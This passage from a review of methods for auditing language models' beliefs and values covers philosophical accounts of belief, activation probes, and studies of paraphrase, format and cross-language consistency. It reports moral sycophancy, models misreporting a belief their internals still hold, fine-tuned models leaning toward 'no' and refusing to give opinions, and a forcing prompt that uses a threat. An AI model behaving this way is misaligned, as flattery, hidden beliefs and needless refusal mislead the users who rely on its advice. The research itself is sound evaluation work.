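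The thresholds at which a model acts matter most for comparing styles, because two opposite answers can express the same belief if their thresholds differ. Smolin and Wilder posed the same choice as a rule ("act if the probability is above 33%"), as a statement of how bad each kind of mistake would be, and as a bet at equivalent odds. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet, although their answers still followed an underlying degree of belief. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

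In the bakery case, given what the owner could gain or lose, a good adviser should warn against signing once the chance of trouble passes 25%. Suppose a model puts that chance at 40% for both formal and casual writers, but warns casual writers only above 50%. It will warn the formal writer and encourage the casual one, even though its belief is the same. A 50% threshold makes sense only if a £60,000 loss is no worse than missing a £20,000 gain, so the model has changed the weight it gives to the owner's savings, which is a value. An auditor can distinguish a change in belief from a change in values by asking for a probability as well as advice. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

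Smolin and Wilder varied the form of the question and the framing of the decision, but not the language or register. The obvious next step would be to infer z from a model's English answers and test how well it predicts the model's Hindi answers.

### One mind in several fragments

In 1982, David Lewis described his own earlier beliefs about Princeton. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were in fragments, that different fragments guided him on different occasions, and that he had never put them together.

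Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain what people do, we have to say both what information they have and under what conditions they can get at it. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* makes this formal by representing one state of mind as a family of credence functions, each of which assigns a degree of confidence to every claim and is tied to a kind of choice.

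In one version of the puzzle about Pierre, he says in French that if New York is pretty, so is London, and in English that London is not pretty. Together, these beliefs imply that New York is not pretty, but Pierre can't draw that conclusion because one belief is available only when he thinks in French and the other only when he thinks in English.

A model that is 90% confident in English that the rent is too high, but only 30% confident in Hindi, might be fragmented in the same way. Unlike the in-between diagnosis, this one suggests a test. The auditor can repeat the model's English reasoning to it in Hindi and ask again. If the model now warns the owner, it probably had the information but didn't use it. But a sycophantic model would accept any suggestion, so the auditor should also try a false reminder.

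A theory that posits a separate fragment for each prompt, though, would predict nothing, because it would fit any behaviour. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation models promising but considers the picture of information stored in separate fragments "a crude simplification". An auditor should assume as few fragments as possible and check them on new questions. If a model had one fragment for each of two languages, for instance, its answers to repeated questions would show high agreement within each language and low agreement between them.

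The theory also fits beliefs better than values. A model that protects the formal writer's savings but the casual writer's mood may have the same facts available in both conversations. Calling this a failure of access would misdescribe a change in priorities.

### Belief as something inside the network

Representationalists think of a belief as an inner state that carries information and plays a certain role in what the system does. Behaviour is evidence of the belief but isn't the belief itself. Such states may be easy to find in language agents, which use a language model together with written records of what they have observed and plan to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents have beliefs in the representationalist's sense because "their language of thought is English". An auditor could read a language agent's records, but with an ordinary chatbot the auditor has to look for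 beliefs in the activations.

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that predicts from a model's activations whether the model treats a sentence as true. Probes can detect something other than that, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree.

The representation should be accurate about things the model ought to know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Contested claims, such as that Keynesian economics is broadly correct, can't be used to check this. Accuracy isn't enough, however. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that scored over 80% on common facts and found that it scored between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had been tracking something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

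The representation should be coherent, meaning that it respects logic and stays the same when a statement is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't. This criterion amounts to an invariance test on activations. Other properties, such as being something that most Westerners believe, can also pass it.

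**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the activations work for different subjects, so that a method developed on the locations of cities also works on the sizes of numbers. When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, there was some evidence against uniformity, because other researchers had found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

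**Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was using that representation.

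The representational view would change the diagnosis in the bakery case. Suppose the model tells the casual writer that the plan is sound, while a probe that meets all four criteria shows that it still treats "the rent is too high" as true. On the dispositional account, the model is in between believing and not believing that the rent is too high. On the representational account, its belief never changed, and it misreports that belief in its reply. The developer would then need to work on the model's honesty, because teaching it more about rents would not help.

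Herrmann and Levinstein examined models' internals partly because they thought behaviour revealed too little about beliefs. Nobody can pay a model its winnings, so a bet seems a poor guide to what it believes. Smolin and Wilder's results have weakened that argument, since the strongest models' answers to hypothetical bets fit the probabilities those models state.

The criteria are for beliefs, and values would need a different list. Coherence, uniformity and use apply to values fairly easily, but accuracy has no clear counterpart because people disagree about which values are correct. A researcher could check a candidate value against choices the model makes elsewhere, but that test would again depend on the model's behaviour.

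### Whose commitment is it?

All these accounts assume that there is one believer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) question this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which describes a language model as a simulator that can play endless characters. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but on their account the simulator has none of its own, and there is no "true authentic voice" behind the characters.

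Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. A chatbot asked what it really thinks of the bakery plan could likewise make up a verdict on the spot to suit the conversation. An auditor can check for this by generating the verdict many times from the same point in the conversation and measuring how often the verdicts agree.

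Role play also undermines the disquotation principle, which does not cover assent given while acting. If a model is always acting, its assent is at most evidence of what the character believes. But Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models that had not been fine-tuned. *Where is the Mind* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer picture in which later training and system prompts shape one helpful assistant, whose behaviour the model predicts by default. That assistant is a more stable subject for an audit than an improvised character.

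Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. "Quasi" means only that we can interpret the behaviour as if it came from beliefs and desires, and leaves open whether they are real. For Chalmers, the quasi-agent is a thread, held together by the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin report that one reason for preferring threads is that a company may pass a single conversation from one model to another. They favour either the model as it runs in one conversation or candidates based on personas, citing research on directions in the activations that go with character traits. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that it makes sense to treat the characters a model plays as having beliefs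 that last through a conversation.

If Chalmers is right, the casual and the formal writer talked to two different quasi-agents. The opposite verdicts would then be a disagreement, like one between two advisers at the same firm, and neither quasi-agent would have contradicted itself. The same question arises for languages, where a model might be one polyglot or many separate speakers. This wouldn't excuse the company, because a customer who gets the worse adviser has still lost money, but it affects what an auditor should compare. For example, if a service sends short casual messages to a cheaper model, the difference between registers is a difference between two models, and retraining either may not be the right remedy.

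Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the model and how much on the particular conversation. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An auditor who samples many final answers from one piece of reasoning will therefore overestimate how consistent the model is. Yet answers given after one piece usually helped to predict those given after another, so they also reflected something common to the model's conversations.

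### The evidence each view would accept

The accounts ask for different evidence, and different results would convince their supporters that a model's commitment varies between English and Hindi.

| Account | Evidence it would accept | What would show a difference between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Behaviour over many settings | The model warns, budgets and advises consistently in one language but not in the other |
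| Interpretive | Behaviour, judged by how well one set of beliefs and values predicts it | English answers predict new English answers well and Hindi ones badly |
| Fragmentation | Behaviour sorted by condition, with reminders | Each language has its own stable answer, and a true reminder removes the gap |
| Representational | Internal representations, and what happens when researchers alter them | A sound probe reads the same claim as true in one language and false in the other |
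| Role play | Behaviour grouped by conversation and character, with internal evidence of personas for some philosophers | The same character keeps its view within a language and changes it between languages |

An auditor looking for commitments has to start with how the model behaves across many settings. Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour can't show whether, for example, a model has lost a belief or is hiding it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*. Even a representationalist needs some behavioural evidence, because the only way to show that a model uses a representation is to change it and see whether the model's advice changes too.

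## Asking the same question in different words

If a model is committed to a view, it should express that view however someone phrases the question. The simplest behavioural evidence comes from asking the same question in several ways. In a paraphrase probe, researchers reword the question and change nothing else. In a format probe, they keep the wording and change what surrounds it, such as the order of the answer options, their labels, or whether the model has to pick one.

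### Writing the versions and checking them

For the bakery, an auditor might start with "Can the shop afford this lease?" and write nine alternatives, such as "Is this lease within the shop's means?" Every version comes with the same plan, stated purpose and answer options. The auditor needs to handle "Is this lease too expensive for the shop?" separately, because a model with a consistent view would answer it with the opposite word.

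Researchers often have another model write different wordings of a question and then check them by hand. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 propose topics, write questions about them and produce about five wordings of each question. Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases and, of the 657 on controversial topics, removed three that changed the meaning. One pair asked whether offering undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship is the government's responsibility, and whether the government should provide one. Someone could deny the responsibility and still favour the policy. For the other languages, annotators judged that the paraphrases in a set asked the same thing more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is a weak standard for an audit, because one mismatched version can look like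 a change of values.

Longer texts are harder to match. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used a model to edit, in various ways, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts. Both thought all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed all five of their checks. The remaining problems were small, such as a shift in tone, though that would matter a great deal in a study of style.

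Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, automatically scored their paraphrases for similarity of meaning before reviewing them by hand. Such a score can catch gross errors, but it would probably miss the difference between "the name's good but the rent's too high" and "the rent's too high but the name's good".

### Scoring the answers

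Suppose an auditor asks a model in ten wordings whether the owner should sign, and offers "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" as options. Seven wordings draw "agree", two draw "neutral" and one draws "disagree". Plurality agreement is the share of the commonest answer, here 70%. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p),

where p is the share of each answer and the sum runs over the answers that occurred. In this case H is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.16 bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same, and with three options it can't exceed log₂(3), about 1.58 bits, which would require an even split.

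Entropy can differ between sets of answers that have the same plurality agreement. If the three dissenting answers had all been "neutral", agreement would still be 70%, but entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. But neither number depends on which answers the model gave. Seven "agree" and three "disagree" also give 0.88 bits, and that result is much more worrying for someone about to sign a lease. An auditor should therefore publish the counts as well.

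Van Nuenen and Sachdeva divide entropy by its maximum possible value to compare questions with different numbers of options. The bakery result is 0.73 on this scale. The same ten replies would have scored 0.50 if the question had offered five answers, so even the adjusted figure depends partly on the questionnaire.

As in any invariance test, the baseline is how often the model gives the same answer when the wording doesn't change. Suppose an auditor asks reworded versions of a question ten times, and the model gives one answer seven times, a second answer twice and a third once. If asking the original question ten times produces the same split, the rewording has made no visible difference.

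### The dispute over older models

Moore and colleagues asked a range of models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations in both totals, and asked 165 people some of the same questions. They measured consistency across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, and across languages. To score each set of versions, they took the probabilities that a model gave to each option, found the central distribution, and averaged the versions' distances from it. A score of 0 means that all versions produced identical probabilities, and the worst possible score with two options is about 0.46.

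The larger models were about as consistent as the people, or more so. Across related questions on one topic, the people averaged 0.29 and Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.19, where a lower score means more consistent answers. Consistency was lower on controversial topics. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the worst possible, and 0 on women's rights. Inconsistency across paraphrases is harder to excuse than inconsistency across related questions, some of which isn't a fault. For example, a person can think euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it.

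Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", none of them neutral. When they asked about each proposition in ten almost identical ways, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of them and a small model from Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". They had turned off random sampling, so the changes in wording caused the contradictions.

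The researchers then asked the models for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed from disagreement to agreement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the format was probably influencing the answers.

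Many models chose an option only when the prompt insisted, sometimes with an added threat such as "or I will lose my job". Whether a model answers can also depend on the style of the request. In a sample of the unusable replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The test cannot record a balanced answer, so forcing a choice measures something the model would not normally do.

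The two studies disagree partly because they tested different models and scored them differently. Moore and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more consistent, and Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on one small model and one older one. Röttger and colleagues also counted a proposition as unstable if any of the ten wordings produced a contradiction. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of reversing the answer, about 40% of propositions would show at least one reversal (1 − 0.95¹⁰). GPT-3.5 was unstable on 23 of 62 propositions, or 37%. The actual reversals clustered on certain propositions, so the assumption of independence isn't quite right, but the calculation shows how a low reversal rate can produce an alarming number of unstable propositions.

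### Format matters more than wording

Format affected larger models too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion-survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human answers. Reversing the options could therefore make a model seem to move from one country's outlook to another's.

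Khan and colleagues also had models assess job applicants' cover letters, and found that preferences changed when the model had to explain itself first or took a different role. They treat the change from hiring manager to career coach as trivial. I'm less sure, since a manager and a coach read a letter for different purposes. The reversed lists are cleaner evidence, and so is the finding in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

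Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared changes to the story with changes to the format of the same Reddit dilemmas, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5. The models had to say who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (disagreement across three identical runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edit, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
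| Added persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions or fixed options | 55.0% |

Averaged across models, the small edits changed verdicts no more often than repetition did. But the edits probably had some effect on GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, which changed 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits and only 3.9% on identical repeats.

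The last row should be read with some caution, because another model sorted the free-form advice into the fixed verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. Still, the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and labelling alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a bakery doesn't supply a list of verdicts either, so an auditor can't assume that a questionnaire predicts the advice they will get.

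### When the right answer is the opposite word

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on logically equivalent rewordings of moral questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether to leave the call and help. In the other, it is whether to stay on the call and not help. Anyone who would help should answer yes to the first and no to the second. The models leaned towards "no" in both cases, in effect advising against both leaving and staying.

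In everyday dilemmas based on the same Reddit forum, switching between "yes" and "no" wordings moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. An ordinary paraphrase probe would miss this bias, because if every version asked whether to help, a model that always said "no" would score 100% plurality agreement. The auditor has to reverse some of the questions and score the action each answer recommends rather than the word "yes" or "no".

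The models also favoured doing nothing. They chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required a change, such as quitting a job, and 99.25% of the time when it required staying put. People chose it about half the time in both cases. A preference for the word "no" can't be a value, but a preference for doing nothing is less clearly an error. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model might hold that view as a value too.

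*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a further experiment on where the biases come from. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the version without fine-tuning did not. Moore and colleagues likewise found that models without fine-tuning were generally more consistent than their chat versions. On their measure, though, a model with no opinions would be perfectly consistent if it gave every option the same probability in every wording, so these results don't show that fine-tuning destroys firm values.

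### How much instability remains

Small models still gave inconsistent answers in 2025. Du and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model rated how closely it resembled a described person on a six-point scale. In another, it chose between two values, and then between two actions, in a social situation. They asked each question ten times and counted a flip if any answer differed. GLM4-9B flipped on every item of the first task and on none of the second. Six options allow more variation than two, which may explain part of the gap.

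A model that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated may still change its answer when the prompt changes slightly. Mistral-7B gave the same answer all ten times on every item of the first task, but after minor changes to the prompts it kept its original answer only about 21% of the time. Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever option came second, and when the researchers swapped the contents of the options, it chose the same action only 36% of the time.

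More capable models look much steadier, at least on repeated questions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and put each one to 12 models ten times. The models answered in free text. For 11 of the 12, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the median entropy was zero. Among 25 physicians it was 0.855 bits out of a possible 1, although that figure reflects differences between physicians rather than changes in one physician's answers. When a model's answers vary less at random, the effect of a new wording is easier to detect.

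In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 ten moral scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. That is encouraging, but with only ten pairs the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points. Madur also had the models answer 100 scenarios with and without reasoning first. The verdict changed on 1% to 9% of them, depending on the model, and the ethical framework the model cited, such as utilitarianism, changed on 9% to 19%. An auditor who counts a model's reasons as substance rather than style would therefore find more instability than one who looks only at verdicts.

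So the contradictions that Röttger and colleagues found between near-identical wordings seem to be much rarer in recent large models. The evidence on answer format is less reassuring. Madur used only one format, so those results can't show whether changing it matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and these still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the sample used to test formats.

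### Rewordings that should change the answer

Rewording a question can add a fact that a good adviser may need to respond to. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied such changes in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against killing or breaking the law. They then spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They averaged each model's answers over three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repeats, so that effects of format would not be mistaken for moral sensitivity.

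Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of a similar size but in a different pattern. People moved most when the victim was someone close (12.2 points) and least when the question spelled out the consequences (8.3 points), whereas spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. A model should not be expected to give the same answer in all these cases. Someone who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger might well do it for their own child, and a model that ignored the difference would not be showing firmer values.

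Some edits are hard to interpret because they may add information as well as change the wording. One Reddit narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the closing question of whether this was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. The events were identical, but the narrator's self-assurance might be a clue to how they had behaved.

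The changes in point of view can be defended in a similar way. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and a reader might reasonably trust a neutral report more than a narrator's own account. But rewriting the story in the first person, without the forum's slang and with "Am I at fault?" at the end, still changed 21.3%. I think this is the most troubling result in the study, because the edit keeps the narrator and mostly changes the register. That makes it closer than most of these experiments to the case of the casual and the formal bakery owner.

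Before testing, an auditor should therefore list each edit with its expected effect. Replacing "afford" with "within the shop's means" should not change the verdict, but cutting the rent from 45% of sales to 10% should. Adding that the owner has put up a family home as security might reasonably make the advice more cautious, and in that case the auditor can only judge whether the size and direction of the shift are sensible.

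### The model that always answers "neutral"

A model that answers "neutral" to everything has 100% plurality agreement and zero entropy, so it passes every invariance test, just as a model that praised every plan would.

Earlier researchers forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale, which has no midpoint, and again found unequal preferences. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They suggest that the ranking came largely from the forced choice. That is plausible, but GPT-4o may have answered neutrally because it values all lives equally or because it chooses the safe option whenever a question sounds sensitive. A test in which neutrality is always acceptable can't distinguish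 these explanations. Asking about ten lives in one country and ten thousand in another would help, since a model that values lives equally should then prefer to save the ten thousand.

It is better to keep the neutral option and add cases where a sensible respondent would not use it. Removing the option doesn't solve the problem, because it forces the model to produce preferences it might never act on.

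Consistency can also improve without better judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports training a model on moral arguments using rewards from the model itself. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of pairs of ambiguous dilemmas, and afterwards on 6.6%. But its rate of moral sycophancy, defined here as siding with the narrator whichever party tells the story, fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%. Showing the model a few arbitrary worked examples without this training reduced reversals further, to 4.3%, but sycophancy was 48.8%. Only carefully chosen examples substantially reduced both, to 2.1% and 26.8%.

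An audit of the bakery advice should therefore report how often the verdict stays the same when only the wording changes, and how often it changes when the rent drops to a level the shop can afford. A model that outputs "it depends" for every owner would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

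## Asking the same question in different languages

In a translation probe, researchers ask a model the same question in several languages and compare the answers. Translating a question changes it much more than rewording does, because every word is different and the model learned those words from mostly different text. Opposite answers in two languages don't prove that a speaker holds two opinions, as Kripke's puzzle about Pierre showed, but they do need an explanation.

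Suppose a model warns the bakery's owner about the rent when asked in English, but encourages them to sign when asked in Hindi. The Hindi question may not mean quite the same thing, the model may understand Hindi less well than English, or it may have learned to give Hindi speakers different advice. Finding a difference like this is much easier than working out which of these caused it.

### Polyglots and multitudes

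*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) suggests that a model might behave like a polyglot, one person who gives the same answer in every language, or like a multitude, a collection of people who each speak one language and have their own values.

To find out which description fits, the researchers used the European Values Study, a survey that human translators had already put into each country's language. The files pairing the translations still needed repair because they matched some questions with blank text or the wrong passage. The researchers ended up with 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and used the 24 with a five-point scale, which mostly runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

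Each question had 5,760 versions, covering 120 orders of the options, eight languages, three endings to the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line) and two kinds of label (letters or numbers). For each version, the researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability, so random sampling did not affect the results. They asked more than 30 open models ten of the questions, then asked the seven models with a plurality agreement above 40% the other 14. Llama-3.1-70B scored highest on the full set, giving its most common answer to a question in 59% of the versions on average, compared with 20% by chance. The figure rose to 77% when the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree".

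Agreement this low could have many causes, so the researchers measured how much of the uncertainty about an answer disappears once we know the language. This quantity is called mutual information:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L),

where H(R) is the entropy of all the answers to a question and H(R | L) is the average entropy within each language. Suppose half of a model's answers are "agree" and half are "disagree", which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, knowing the language removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If its answers split evenly within every language, the mutual information is zero, although the model is just as inconsistent overall.

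On the three-point scale, language accounted for an average of 0.19 to 0.35 bits of entropy across the seven models. Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest figure, about 22% of its total entropy (0.187 out of 0.84 bits), so most of its inconsistency had other causes. The order of the options, which should not matter, accounted for 0.21 bits.

Labat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language is the most informative of the four factors they varied, but this depends on how they adjust for the number of values each factor can take. They divide by a sum that includes the factor's own entropy, which is 6.9 bits for 120 option orders but only 3 bits for eight languages, so the adjustment favours language. Without it, order was more informative than language for four of the seven models. The unadjusted figures favour order, however, because a factor with many values can look informative by chance.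 Language and option order seem to have mattered about equally.

The effect of language varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. All seven models rejected the idea that men should have priority over women for jobs in all eight languages. They agreed almost unanimously that same-sex couples make equally good parents. Language mattered most on whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether work should come before spare time, whether adult children must look after ailing parents, and whether having children is a duty to society. On work and spare time, Llama-3.1-70B's most common answer was "agree" in two languages, neutral in three and "disagree" in three.

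One explanation Labat and colleagues offer is that developers fine-tune models to avoid harm, which makes their answers about discrimination and the environment consistent across languages but does not affect their answers about work and family. This would also explain why different models gave the same answers to the questions that each answered consistently. If the explanation is right, an auditor who tests only sensitive topics will overestimate how consistent a model's other values are across languages. The researchers did not test this explanation or reword the questions within a language, and the models they studied date from 2024.

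### Swiss votes in four languages

The best models of 2026 are far more consistent, at least on yes-or-no questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models short official summaries of 48 proposals from Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked them to vote yes or no. The Swiss government publishes its explanations in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers, so Barmettler did not have to translate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the German questions, which left eight models to compare.

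| Model | Yes, French | Yes, German | Yes, Romansh | Yes, Italian | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52% | 45% | 46% | 51% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 6% | 13% | 10% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 54% | 58% | 56% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 54% | 40% | 77.1% |
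| Llama 4 Maverick | 54% | 65% | 58% | 94% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 19% | 17% | 82% | 38% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on one proposal, Claude on three, and Mistral on half of the proposals. These figures ignore refusals, so a model that answered in three languages and declined in the fourth could still count as consistent.

DeepSeek's share of yes votes stayed between 54% and 60% across languages, but its answers to about a fifth of the proposals changed with the language. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the totals, so an auditor has to compare languages one question at a time.

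A large difference in the totals isn't necessarily political either. Llama voted yes to 94% of the proposals in Italian. Yes was the progressive answer to 23 of the 48 proposals and the conservative answer to 17, so Llama must have said yes to nearly all of both kinds. It probably just tends to say yes in Italian, much as other models tend to say no to moral questions in English. Mistral went from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure leaves out the 42% of questions it refused. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower the figure to about 48%.

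The German- and French-speaking regions of Switzerland often vote differently. Barmettler checked whether the models' German and French answers differed on the same proposals as the regions' votes, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was −0.23 and not statistically significant, although the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

GPT-5.4's consistency may come from memorized vote results rather than a political commitment. Its German answers matched the actual result on 97.9% of the proposals, and a model that had memorized those results from news coverage could give the same answer in all four languages. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but that comparison used as few as eight votes per model. Invented proposals would be a better test because they have no results to memorize.

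Barmettler also gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendum proposals, most of the eight models agreed more with centrist parties, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its place on the referendums. Some of the difference may come from the format, since Smartvote has four answer options and the referendums had two. Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but become cautious when a proposal has specific costs.

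A claim that a model is "more left-wing in French" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the questions asked. Barmettler gave the questionnaire only in German, so nobody knows whether the language gaps on the referendums would also have appeared on the questionnaire.

### When scores move but rankings hold

A model's score can shift between languages while its position relative to other models stays much the same. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) used 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. Half set religious values against secular ones, and the other half set obedience against what the researchers call emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality. A model's score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its choices that favor the secular or emancipative side. Eleven models answered the scenarios in both English and Russian.

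In Russian, ten of the eleven models moved towards the emancipative end of one scale, and seven moved towards the secular end of the other. The average shifts, ignoring direction, were 0.029 and 0.036. These shifts are small but unlikely to be noise, because the models gave nearly the same answers every time. When the researchers split the runs in one language into two halves, the halves never differed by more than 0.0013. The model's role had a much larger effect than the language. In the English test, the average score across all 20 models was 0.80 when a model judged someone else's behaviour and 0.57 when it acted for a user.

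Whether the shifts are statistically significant depends on the unit of analysis. After correction for multiple tests, 11 of the 22 comparisons remain significant if each of the roughly 3,200 responses per model and scale is a separate observation, but none does if each scenario counts once. Didenko and colleagues rightly prefer to count scenarios, because thirty identical answers to one question provide hardly more information than one. The models did answer these scenarios differently in Russian, but a new set of scenarios might not show the same shift.

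The direction of the shift is also uncertain. The secular or emancipative choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, and the researchers kept the order fixed in the main experiment. A slightly stronger preference for the second option in Russian would therefore look the same as a change of values. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its records don't give the sample size.

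The models ranked fairly similarly in English and Russian, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two orders. This would reassure someone choosing between models, but it is less useful to an auditor of one model, because every model could become more permissive in Russian without the ranking changing. The result may also depend on the type of question. In an earlier study with shorter questions and five languages, the same team often found larger differences between languages within one model than between models in one language.

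In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, option order and other features for each model and setting. Changing the language often moved a model's score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on scales that run from −10 to +10. Less widely used languages such as Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could move a score about as far as French or German did.

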